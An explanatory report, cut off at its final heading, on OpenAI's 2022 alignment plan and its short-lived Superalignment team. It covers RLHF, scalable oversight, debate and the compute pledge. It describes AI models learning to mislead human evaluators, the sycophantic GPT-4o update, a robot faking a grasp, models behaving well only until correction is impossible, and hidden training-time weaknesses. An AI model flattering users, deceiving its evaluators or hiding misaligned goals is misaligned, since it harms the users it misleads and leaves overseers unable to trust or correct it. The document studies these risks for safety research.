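# OpenAI's AI-assisted evaluation plan and Superalignment research, 2022–2024: what it found and what became of it

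## What problem was OpenAI trying to solve?

Alignment means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. In August 2022, three months before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Our approach to alignment research*, a plan for aligning systems far more capable than the ones it then had. OpenAI would train models on human feedback, train models to help people evaluate other models, and eventually train models to do alignment research. A dedicated group, the Superalignment team, took up the work in July 2023 and lasted until May 2024. Both the plan and the team were meant to address a problem with the usual way of training a chatbot, which depends on people telling good output from bad. OpenAI expected people to lose this ability as models improved.

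### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Developers first pretrain a language model by running a very large amount of text through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network picks up a great deal of knowledge this way, but it learns to continue text, so it may well follow a question with more questions, as a web page might. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called this objective misaligned because predicting web text is different from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers address this with fine-tuning, a second, much shorter round of training on data they choose to change how the model behaves.

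Ouyang and colleagues worked at OpenAI, and the models they produced, called InstructGPT, are the ones the 2022 plan built on. They hired 40 contractors as labelers, collected example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 model to imitate those answers. Then came reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same prompt.
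2. Labelers rank the answers from best to worst.
3. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those rankings. It reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score.
4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher.

In the third step, the reward model assigns a probability of σ(r(A) − r(B)) to a labeler preferring answer A over answer B, where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead for A gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the labelers' actual choices as closely as possible. The reward model can then stand in for the labelers. The last step of InstructGPT's training used 31,000 prompts without any human labels.

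Labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. On tasks where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, the rate of made-up material fell from 41% with GPT-3 to 21% with InstructGPT. OpenAI said the fine-tuning took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3, plus about 20,000 hours of human feedback.

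RLHF is appealing partly because people can judge things they could not do or even describe. In *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI reported teaching a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of video clips, which took less than an hour of one person's time. The researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule for backflips by hand, which produced a clumsier flip. RLHF keeps this advantage only as long as people judge the results well.

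### Where the method breaks

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) introduced OpenAI's problem with the example of a model that is much better than any human programmer and writes a million lines of complicated code. No reviewer could reliably tell whether the program does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the model is answering questions about it honestly.

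The labelers still have to pick a winner, so they go by what they can see, such as whether the program runs on the few inputs they try, whether the comments are tidy, and whether the summary is confidently worded. The reward model learns to score these features highly because they predicted the labelers' choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce more of them. A clean-looking program with a hidden flaw can now outscore a correct one that looks messy. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive, because the training signal never included the information that the flaw existed.

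OpenAI called this "a fundamental limitation" of RLHF in 2022, and warned that its models might learn to tell evaluators what they want to hear. It had already seen a small case in the 2017 work, when a simulated robot that was meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth. They could do this because they had seen on video what the robot was doing, but there may be nobody who can spot a similar problem in the million-line program.

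It is harder to say how strongly ordinary RLHF pushes language models in this direction. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known experiment, described in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to solve programming problems, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program. After RLHF, people approved of the outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often, depending on the setup, but the outputs were barely more correct. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as right rose by about 24 points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

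Those effect sizes are unusable as estimates of what normal RLHF does. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that 86 to 88% of the examples no longer held enough information to settle the question. The code also never gave the reward model the story. A model trained this way can readily learn to sound right but has almost no way to learn to be right. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the question-answering setups and moved to a newer base model, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the gaming of the reward model disappeared. They did not rerun the human study or repair the other setups, so the refutation is partial.

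Chandna and colleagues do accept the general claim that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in real products, through feedback from users rather than hired labelers. OpenAI described one such case in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An April 2025 update to GPT-4o had added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the company believed that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the rollout started. Earlier trials with a small group of users had looked fine because the users liked the model. This case is milder than the million-line one, since anyone reading the flattery calmly could recognize it, but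 it shows approval diverging from quality in a system with a very large audience.

### Scalable oversight

Research on this limit is called scalable oversight, and it develops methods that help people judge AI outputs too difficult for them to judge unaided. The term originally had more to do with how often people could give feedback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw out stray candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Its owners could judge any particular case, but not often enough to train the robot. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) instead describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. This problem is considerably worse because more hours of human labor do not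 fix it.

OpenAI's plan named three proposals, all from 2018, as techniques it wanted to use.

OpenAI's main work followed a proposal called recursive reward modeling. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, proposed training an assistant on tasks people can judge, using it to help people judge a harder task, and repeating the process. For example, if someone were training a model to write fantasy novels, assistants would help them judge each draft by summarizing the plot, checking the grammar and following the characters' development.

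In debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which one model recommends Bali for a vacation, the other objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge has to assess only this line of argument. The method depends on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

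*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes a version of iterated amplification in which a person breaks a hard question into easier ones, copies of the current model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly, which makes its copies more useful in the next round.

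The proposals all depend on people being able to check work they could not have produced, provided something breaks the checking into manageable pieces. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, give an everyday example: confirming a bug that someone has pointed out is easier than finding it. Irving and colleagues made the idea mathematical by replacing the human judge with a fast algorithm, one whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question. Such a judge can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a single model's answer. If it judges a debate between two perfect players, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long that takes. Computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than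 NP. The theorem requires flawless debaters and a judge who never gets tired or falls for rhetoric, so Irving and colleagues presented it as an analogy and left the behavior of real people to experiment.

In 2018 there was little experimental evidence to go on. Irving and colleagues had debating programs reveal single pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, and with six pixels its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person. Leike and colleagues offered a research agenda and said its success was not guaranteed. They also warned that when one assistant is built on top of another, small mistakes in an early assistant may grow into larger ones in later assistants, which is probably the most serious worry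 about the method.

In a later experiment with real people, Bowman and colleagues found that participants who could chat with an unreliable AI assistant did better on difficult questions than either the assistant or people working alone. Research on debate also continues. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out how debate training might support an argument that an AI research agent is safe, and listed the open problems that stand in the way. As late as October 2026, however, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reported no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production.

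### Better judges, or models that go beyond their judges

All of this is meant to improve the judgment that goes into training. OpenAI later also pursued a second approach, which was to accept that the judgment will be weak and test whether a capable model can learn the right thing from it anyway. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced the new team, listed both approaches. It used "scalable oversight" to mean using AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems, and "generalization" to mean understanding and controlling how models extend human oversight to tasks that people cannot supervise.

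Under assisted evaluation, another model reads the million-line program and shows the reviewer a function that deletes the wrong files. The reviewer looks at that function and marks the program down, so a person still judges the hard case, with help. Under generalization, reviewers grade only small programs, or grade large ones badly, and developers rely on the trained model to apply the reviewers' intended standard to programs the reviewers could not assess.

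Burns and colleagues thought this could work because a model able to write complicated code probably already has some internal grasp of whether the code does what the user asked. Weak supervision would then only need to bring out what the model already knows, not teach it from scratch. They also noted that the approach could fail if the model learned to imitate its supervisors, including their mistakes.

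The two approaches can fail in different ways, so they need different evidence. Assisted evaluation fails if the assistant misses a flaw or talks the reviewer out of a correct judgment. Researchers can measure this by planting known flaws and counting how many the reviewers catch. Generalization has no reviewer to test in the cases that matter most, so researchers have to build stand-in experiments in which they know the right answers but withhold them. They then have to argue that the results carry over to systems for which nobody has the right answers. Developers can also combine the approaches, since better labels give a model a better basis for generalizing.

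OpenAI's work on these ideas ran over about two years:

- June 2022: Saunders and colleagues publish their paper on models that write critiques to help human evaluators.
- August 24, 2022: OpenAI publishes its alignment plan.
- July 5, 2023: OpenAI announces the Superalignment team, with the goal of solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence in four years.
- December 2023: Burns and colleagues publish the team's main paper on generalization, and OpenAI announces $10 million in grants for outside researchers.
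- May 2024: The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, leave, and OpenAI disbands the team, as Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous kind of AI*.
- June 2024: OpenAI publishes its work on CriticGPT, a model that points out bugs in code.
- July 2024: OpenAI publishes its prover-verifier paper, on training models to write solutions that people can check.

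## What was the 2022 plan, and what did its critics say?

In August 2022, OpenAI published a plan by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The three proposed to push existing alignment techniques as far as possible on the most capable models available and document where the techniques failed. OpenAI expected this to achieve a lot "even without fundamentally new alignment ideas", and hoped it would produce AI systems aligned well enough to substantially advance alignment research themselves. They set aside the question of whose intentions an AI should follow.

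### The three pillars

The plan's first pillar was RLHF, and OpenAI's evidence for it was InstructGPT. OpenAI acknowledged that InstructGPT sometimes failed to follow simple instructions, made false statements, and did not reliably refuse harmful requests. Some customers also found it much less creative than the original models, a problem OpenAI had not noticed from public benchmarks. OpenAI valued its commercial service partly for this kind of feedback. But most of what customers asked for was easy for people to judge, so OpenAI did not expect RLHF alone to be enough to align AGI.

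The second pillar was to train models that help people evaluate other models, and OpenAI had three early examples. A book-summarizing model also wrote chapter summaries, so that someone who had not read the book could judge the summary of the whole. WebGPT, a model that browsed the web, supported its answers with quotes and links. A third model wrote critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws, even in summaries that people had written to be misleading. In each case, a patient person could have checked the work alone by reading the book or looking up the facts. OpenAI wanted assistance that would also work on very creative solutions, where an evaluator has to tell a brilliant idea from a deceptive one. It gave the example of move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts at first took for a mistake.

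The third pillar was to train AI systems to do alignment research. People would gradually shift from producing research to reviewing what the systems produced, until the systems did almost all of the intellectual work. Each generation of systems would help make the next one better aligned. OpenAI had no experimental evidence for this. It thought later versions of InstructGPT, WebGPT and its programming model Codex could serve as a foundation, but said that existing models were not capable enough and that it did not know when models would be.

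### The argument for automating alignment research

The case for the third pillar therefore rested on an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows an alignment method that would keep working however capable AI becomes, and finding one is probably very difficult.
2. People do not have to find it themselves if they can build an AI system that makes faster and better progress on alignment than they do.
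3. Evaluating alignment research is substantially easier than producing it, especially with AI assistance, so people can supervise such a system.
4. The system needs human-level ability only in the relevant fields, so it should be easier to align than a general-purpose system or one much smarter than people.

Leike had sketched this idea in March 2022 in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. A "minimal viable product" is a startup term for the simplest version of a product that is good enough to use. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike (2022) wrote that such a system would not need an internet connection, persistent memory, or long-term goals. Developers could remove some of its knowledge of other fields as a precaution. It could also be slow and expensive, since it would not have to compete for customers with less carefully aligned products.

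OpenAI listed five limitations of its own plan:

- It gave too little weight to robustness (whether a model still behaves well under unusual or hostile conditions) and to interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model). OpenAI was underinvesting in both.
- AI assistance could amplify even subtle inconsistencies, biases and vulnerabilities in the assistant.
- Aligning AGI would probably involve very different problems from aligning the models of 2022, and a sudden jump in AI development could make most of the earlier lessons useless.
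- The hardest part of alignment might have nothing to do with producing a good training signal, although a good signal would still be necessary.
- The least capable model that could help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it was not properly aligned.

The last of these is the most serious because it contradicts the fourth premise. If it is true, researchers have to solve much of the alignment problem before they can safely use the system that was supposed to help them solve it. OpenAI acknowledged that its own models would be little help in that case.

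Most of the public criticism appeared on two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Much of it answered *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (Bensinger and Yudkowsky, 2022). Both worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares disagreed with OpenAI's approach, which the post summed up as using relatively unaligned AI to align AI. They still strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish its plan, and challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish theirs. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had one. Bensinger and Yudkowsky also asked readers to write down their own criticisms of OpenAI's plan before MIRI published any. Leike thanked the people who did, and replied with his essay on optimism, which he did not expect to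 persuade most of them.

### Is research easier to check than to do?

Leike gave examples from many fields to show that evaluation is usually easier than generation. Spectators can tell who is winning a soccer match, shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and managers can assess employees without redoing their work. Most computer scientists also believe that some mathematical problems have solutions that are quick to check but very slow to find.

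Leike's evidence about research came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that once had separate committees review the same papers. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing it about 12, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept it. He called this agreement incredibly high and compared it with the 70 to 80% agreement among OpenAI's own labelers.

The comparison is weaker than the raw agreement rates suggest, because committees agree by chance more often than labelers do. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of its submissions, so two committees that accepted papers at random would still agree about 62.5% of the time (0.25² + 0.75²). Labelers choosing at random between two answers would agree 50% of the time. The committees closed about 39% of the gap between chance and perfect agreement, and the labelers closed 40 to 60%. Two committees can also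 agree because they both missed the same flaw. Still, the figures support Leike's more modest point that short reviews provide some real information about long projects.

Leike himself named some exceptions. For example, writing your own signature is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine. He also admitted that none of his examples proved the principle for alignment research, but he thought rejecting it would be awkward. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find a solution independently.

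Critics mostly worried about training an AI system to satisfy its reviewer. In the discussion under *A minimal viable product for alignment*, one commenter objected that selecting for research that looks promising also selects for research that fools people. Another commenter illustrated this with invented numbers. If 2²⁰⁰ possible documents would strike a reviewer as good alignment proposals, and 2¹⁰⁰ of them would actually work, a document picked at random from the promising ones has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of working. Choosing the most impressive-looking one does not help, because all of them already look good.

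A third commenter answered that, by the same arithmetic, almost all convincing proposals from human researchers would be worthless, and they are not. The reply was that human authors mostly try to be right and can examine their own reasoning, so their mistakes are honest ones. A system trained to score well with reviewers might search for the mistakes that reviewers miss. The counting argument shows that good research needs some source other than the reviewer's approval. It does not show that a trained model would search for such mistakes, since a trained model does not draw documents at random.

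Leike distinguished two versions of the claim. In the strong version, people can tell good alignment proposals from bad ones on their own, or at least never accept a bad one. Rejecting good proposals by mistake would matter less, because the system could always produce more. If this version were true, ordinary RLHF would be enough to train the automated researcher, but Leike conceded that it was probably false. He defended the weaker claim that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them. This makes the third pillar depend on the second, because without good evaluation assistants there is no safe way to use the automated researcher's work.

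Leike also agreed that work designed to deceive is harder to check than honest work. In his December essay, he described how a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model just by controlling the random numbers used in its training. A reviewer who had never heard of this trick would approve the code. Reviewers might also be unable to run suspicious code, in which case he thought it could be easier to rewrite the program from scratch than to find the flaw.

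An AI system might also reach a correct answer but be unable to explain it. Leike discussed a hypothetical system that designs a drug by predicting its effects on the body, but gives no explanation that a person could follow. Even with an equally capable assistant, people could not tell whether the drug was safe without a trial, and a trial could miss effects that take many years to appear. Leike proposed rejecting any work that comes without adequate evidence. This would discard some correct work, but he thought that loss was acceptable in automated alignment research. His proposal is reasonable as long as enough of the important ideas can be explained.

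How well this applies depends on the kind of research. Proofs and experiments give a reviewer something definite to check, but alignment also involves vague concepts and philosophical questions. Leike was less optimistic about AI help with philosophy, and told a reader he was not sure that evaluation was always easier than generation there. But he doubted that preventing the most serious failures required solving many new philosophical problems.

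*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* (2023) accepted that evaluation is probably easier than generation but argued that it is still hard. It listed ten well-known pieces of alignment research, from mathematical theory to RLHF experiments, and predicted that experts would disagree about which were promising. Leike had made a similar observation about conceptual work, where researchers largely disagree about what counts as progress, so he preferred experiments with measurable results. The critique argued that easier work is not a solution if it leaves out the most important problems. Neither side had a test that could settle this in 2022, because nobody had an automated researcher whose work they could grade. *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) later adopted the term "alignment MVP" but still began its survey of possible failures with evaluation, even for AI systems that are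 not working against people.

### Flaws in the assistant

Because Leike relied on AI assistance to defend the evaluation claim, the assistant's reliability became more important. A commenter under Bensinger and Yudkowsky's challenge argued that a model in training can learn to fool an AI critic just as it can learn to fool a person. The critic would have to find every serious flaw, since the model could learn to produce the kinds of flaw the critic overlooks. On easy tasks, developers can list the flaws and train the critic on any it missed, but they have no such list for tasks that people cannot judge.

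OpenAI had already conceded that assistance could amplify an assistant's biases. Leike proposed to measure the problem by deliberately making some answers better or worse, then comparing how well people could tell the versions apart with different kinds of assistance. He also wanted people to check the assistants' work separately, not only the final result. These measures are useful for comparing assistants, but they cover only the kinds of flaws researchers think to plant.

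Another measure was the discriminator-critique gap, which is how much better a model is at detecting that an answer is flawed than at describing the flaw. A large gap would mean that the model could detect problems it did not report. Leike said that OpenAI had found a surprisingly small gap and had since struggled to produce a clear example of such underreporting, even in tasks built for the purpose. He found this encouraging, though it worried him that the gap did not shrink as models grew.

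Leike was much more cautious about relying on generalization to tasks that people cannot check. He wrote that developers who mainly depended on it would be "flying blind", because they could not tell when it stopped working. He wanted highly capable systems always to have some chance of being checked, including after release. A year later he was co-leading a team whose main paper studied generalization from weak supervision, so the research program had become broader than the one he defended in 2022.

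### Could a useful assistant be safe?

Critics of the fourth premise doubted that an AI system could do original research and still be too narrow to be dangerous. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023) pointed out that research is widely thought to require general reasoning. Researchers at MIRI and people close to them argued that good alignment research requires skill at planning how to reach a goal, and that a system could use this skill to seek power.

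Leike answered with the example of a theorem prover, which would take a mathematical statement and return a proof or a counterexample. A simple program could check every proof, so people would not have to trust the system that wrote it. This shows that some useful assistants can be quite safe, but not that a system that takes over almost all alignment research would be, because somebody still has to decide which statements are worth proving and whether they describe the real problem. Leike believed that experiments with fairly ordinary AI systems would show whether he was right.

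A more technical objection concerned how anyone would know that the assistant was aligned. Another commenter under the MIRI challenge argued that an intelligent system with the wrong goals would behave well during training if it understood that developers would otherwise change it or refuse to release it. Good behavior would then be about equally likely from an aligned system and a misaligned one. Bayes' rule shows what follows from this:

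odds of alignment after the test = odds before the test × P(good behavior | aligned) / P(good behavior | misaligned)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds do not change. Someone who thought a system was 99 times more likely to be misaligned than aligned should still think so after it passes a thousand tests.

Leike replied that he had not yet seen a convincing demonstration of language models developing hidden goals of this kind. If a model did start to pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, developers with a reliable way to evaluate its behavior could notice and retrain it. This works for a model that misbehaves where people can see and correct it, but it does not help much with one that waits to misbehave until people can no longer correct it, which was the case the commenter had in mind. Better interpretability tools might detect such a model, but OpenAI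 had said it was underinvesting in interpretability.

The main disagreement is over whether models will become useful for alignment research before they can deceive their developers in this way. One participant in the discussion of Leike's March post guessed that there would be at least five to ten years in which models could do useful alignment work without deceiving anyone. OpenAI acknowledged in its own list of limitations that the ability to deceive might come first. Nobody in these exchanges had strong evidence either way, and the two sides disagreed partly about who should have to provide it. Leike accepted that the burden of proof always lies with whoever wants to show that a new system is sufficiently aligned.

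### Speeding up the wrong research

An AI system that helps with alignment research would probably also help developers build more powerful AI. Leike admitted that most of his team's daily work was ordinary machine learning, such as writing code, training models and looking at plots. Automating that work would mean automating machine learning research in general, so AI could advance very quickly while alignment researchers tried to keep up.

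Leike thought that other researchers would automate machine learning as soon as they could, whatever the alignment team did. He also thought automation would make it easier to shift resources to alignment. Alignment research was short of skilled people in 2022, but once AI systems did the work, a company could speed it up by giving it more computing power. He expected that asking for computing power would be easier than asking colleagues to stop work they were excited about. He added that some tasks, such as clarifying concepts and choosing which problems to work on, would help alignment more than they helped AI development in general, but choosing problems was also the task he would least like to entrust to a model whose alignment was in doubt.

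*Thoughts on the OpenAI alignment plan* called the first of these replies strange, because even if other people are going to automate AI research anyway, alignment won't necessarily keep pace. It described two ways for the plan to work. OpenAI could build an assistant that was better at alignment research than at other AI research, which seemed unlikely, or it could build a general research assistant and use it only for alignment. The second option would take a lot of discipline and security, against strong commercial pressure to use the assistant for everything. According to the critique, OpenAI should say so if it intended the second option.

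This seems to be the weakest part of Leike's defense, because it depends on decisions his team did not control. He showed that a company could move computing power to alignment, but not that OpenAI would. The staffing at the time was not reassuring. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023) counted about seven people on OpenAI's scalable alignment team, out of roughly 400 at the company, and attributed this to a shortage of suitable researchers rather than bad faith.

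### Milestones and stopping conditions

Some critics were more concerned with what OpenAI would do if the plan's premises proved false than with whether they were true. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* criticized the plan for having no timetable, no agreed way to measure alignment, and no criteria for moving from one pillar to the next. A long comment under the MIRI challenge asked OpenAI to state its assumptions, publish predictions that could prove them wrong, and set up a process that would force it to change course if those predictions failed. The commenter called the document a plan for making a plan because its central step was to build an AI that would make people smarter and then try again.

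Leike replied that researchers make faster progress once they have a basic working system and a measure of whether each change improves it. He suggested several measures besides the discriminator-critique gap and the accuracy of assisted reviewers: how often people preferred a model's answers, how much effort it took to break its safety measures, and how useful alignment researchers found it as an assistant. He conceded that models would eventually learn to fool human evaluators, and that none of these measures could track progress all the way to a full solution.

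That answers part of the complaint about measurement. But Leike set no threshold for any of the measures, so no result would commit OpenAI to delaying a more capable model or giving up on an approach. The S.M.A.R.T. critique doubted that the company's chief executive would agree to stop capabilities work if the alignment team asked. It also suggested that OpenAI might be using alignment research mainly to improve its image. A commenter objected that a lack of detail in a short document is poor evidence of bad intentions, and the critic agreed that the suggestion was very speculative.

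The Superalignment team later filled one of these gaps by setting a four-year deadline. In 2023 Leike told 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, that the approach was "pretty likely" to work, and one reason he gave was again that evaluation is relatively easy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the company's commitment in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), but he remained deeply skeptical of the plan because he did not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

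## What did the Superalignment team promise, and why did it last less than a year?

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, which would work out how people could control superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans. The company thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might lead to human extinction, and it admitted that it had no way to control one. Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, and they had four years to solve the core technical problems.

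The team lasted ten and a half months. Sutskever stopped working at OpenAI in November 2023 after helping to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned. Leike resigned the following May. He said that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then broke up the team and reassigned its members.

### An automated alignment researcher

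The team's central goal was now to automate alignment research, which had been the last of the three pillars in the 2022 plan. OpenAI wanted to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on vast amounts of compute to help align increasingly capable systems.

Leike explained the idea that summer to the podcast host Daniel Filan, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. AI systems would take over one kind of task after another, such as running experiments or suggesting what to try next, and people would concentrate on the rest. Leike thought the systems would have to do 99% or 99.9% of the tasks to be really productive. If people still have to do one task in ten, they can get through at most ten times as much research, however good the AI is at the other nine, whereas having to do only one in a hundred would let them get through up to a hundred times as much.

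Leike told 80,000 Hours that he expected models to become good at machine learning research even though his team was not working toward that. He saw the team's job as making such models trustworthy enough for people to rely on their alignment work.

Filan raised the familiar objection that making such a system safe might already require the solution it was supposed to find. Leike replied that at first the system would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, and that it could do this through small, self-contained tasks.

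Filan doubted that small tasks could add up to 99.9% of the field, because choosing the next experiment requires a view of the whole problem. Leike replied that developers could describe the broader goals in the prompt. He added that people could reward a suggestion for looking better than their own ideas, without waiting years to see how it turned out. That would keep training focused on the short term, but people would still have to recognize a good research direction.

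OpenAI described three stages of work to align the first automated researcher:

1. **Training.** Develop a training method that still works on tasks people cannot judge unaided, through assisted evaluation and generalization.
2. **Validation.** Check the result by searching automatically for bad behavior (robustness) and for signs of trouble inside the network (automated interpretability).
3. **Stress tests.** Deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that the other methods catch the worst kinds of misalignment.

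Leike wanted to keep validation separate from training. If developers trained a model until an interpretability tool stopped finding signs of deception, they would probably just make the tool useless. If they trained a model with AI-assisted evaluation, they would need a different method to check that model. He suggested training one model through assisted evaluation and another through generalization, then having the two check each other's answers.

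For the stress tests, Leike wanted models that lied consistently to pursue a harmless goal. For example, researchers could train a model to run a Python command that did nothing, or to get a person to say a certain catchphrase, while avoiding detection. They could then measure how much help the model needed to get past their checks. He ruled out training a model to copy itself out of the company's computers, because the model might succeed.

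### What had changed since 2022

OpenAI had admitted in 2022 that it was underinvesting in robustness and interpretability, and it now made both part of the plan. It also added stress tests, which partly answered critics who had asked how anyone would recognize a model that behaved well only until people could no longer correct it. The tests could show whether OpenAI's tools caught deceptive models that its own researchers had made, but a model that became deceptive on its own might look different.

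Leike had also become less wary of relying on generalization. He told Filan that Sutskever kept asking what would be possible if researchers understood how models behave on tasks unlike their training. Leike had come to think experiments could help answer that question.

In 2022, half of OpenAI's alignment team worked on its most capable current models, and the other half worked on problems that future models might cause. After ChatGPT became a big product, the work on current models spread to many other teams and probably occupied more than a hundred people. The half that had worked on future models became the core of Superalignment, which had about 20 members in July 2023. Leike expected it to have about 30 by the end of the year and probably never more than 100, since AI systems were supposed to do most of the work.

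Papers by team members mention three smaller teams within Superalignment: Generalization, Scalable Oversight and Games. Collin Burns led much of the early work on generalization. The Games team trained models by having them play against each other, as in the prover-verifier research.

### What would have counted as success

OpenAI said in a footnote to the announcement that solving the problem included convincing machine learning and safety researchers, with evidence and arguments, that it was solved. This standard is demanding because experts in the field disagree even about which research is promising. OpenAI added that if it could not reach very high confidence, it hoped its findings would at least help others plan.

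Leike gave Filan a rough schedule, working backward from the deadline:

- **Mid-2025:** The team has a good idea of which techniques could align the automated researcher, and most of the remaining work is engineering.
- **Mid-2026:** The automated researcher is mostly finished.
- **Mid-2027:** The team has used it to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence.

The schedule depended on how quickly AI models improved. OpenAI had already tried using GPT-4 for alignment research and found it wasn't smart enough to be very useful. If later models weren't good enough either, Leike said, the project would take longer, but the problem would also be less urgent. If the models were ready but the alignment methods weren't, the team would have to tell the public that it had missed its goal. In that case, he thought the leading AI companies should put more resources into alignment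 and slow their work on capabilities.

Leike estimated an 85% chance that some version of the plan would eventually align superintelligence, though not necessarily within the four-year deadline. His estimate a year earlier was about 60%. When Filan mentioned a play-money prediction market that put the team's chances at 15%, Leike pointed out that the market was about success within four years, which could be much harder.

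Leike had become more optimistic partly because RLHF had worked much better than he expected, and because language models already knew a lot about what people want. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that a model can know what people want without sharing their goals. Leike agreed that getting models to care was the main problem and that his team still had to solve it, so his 85% rested largely on progress he expected to make.

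He was more worried about measuring alignment than about improving it. He most feared a situation in which a company had a model that was probably safe, its experts were still uneasy, and every week of delay cost a lot of money. More precise measurements of alignment would leave less room for argument. At OpenAI, he said, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company would make the final decision on releasing a model.

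### The 20% pledge

OpenAI promised compute for the plan and worded the promise in two ways. At the top of the announcement, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would provide the compute over the next four years for "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment". The new team was its main bet on basic research, but it expected many teams to contribute.

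"Secured to date" made the promise a fixed quantity. Leike explained that it covered everything OpenAI could use in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered. Suppose that came to 100 units. OpenAI had then promised 20 units, however much more it bought later. If its total grew to 400 units, those 20 would be only 5% of it. In general:

promised share of current compute = 20% × (compute secured by July 2023) / (current compute)

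Many people missed this. A Center for AI Safety newsletter said the team had 20% of OpenAI's compute, and Quartz later reported a promise of 20% of the company's computing power over four years. 80,000 Hours said in its introduction to an interview with Leike that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its compute.

OpenAI did not say how it would spread the compute over the four years. A source told Kahn, who investigated the pledge for *Fortune*, that the team never learned whether it meant 20% each year, 5% a year, or perhaps 1 or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth. Under the third schedule, 14 to 17 of the 20 percentage points would come in the final year.

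OpenAI also did not clearly promise all of the compute to the Superalignment team. The later sentence in the announcement assigns the compute to the problem and mentions other teams, although the opening sentence reads like a promise to this team. A few weeks after the announcement, Leike likewise told 80,000 Hours that the compute was "not necessarily for this particular team". His team might develop a method, for example, and another might use most of the compute to scale it up.

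Even so, the commitment was large, and Leike thought it might exceed all other investment in alignment combined. Asked why it wasn't larger, he said that OpenAI also needed a lot of compute to keep training leading models. He admitted that his team still had to work out how to use the compute well and that none of its methods were ready to run at full scale. That was a reasonable case for providing less at first, but he expected that a team with a good plan could get more than 20% if it needed it.

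### What the team received

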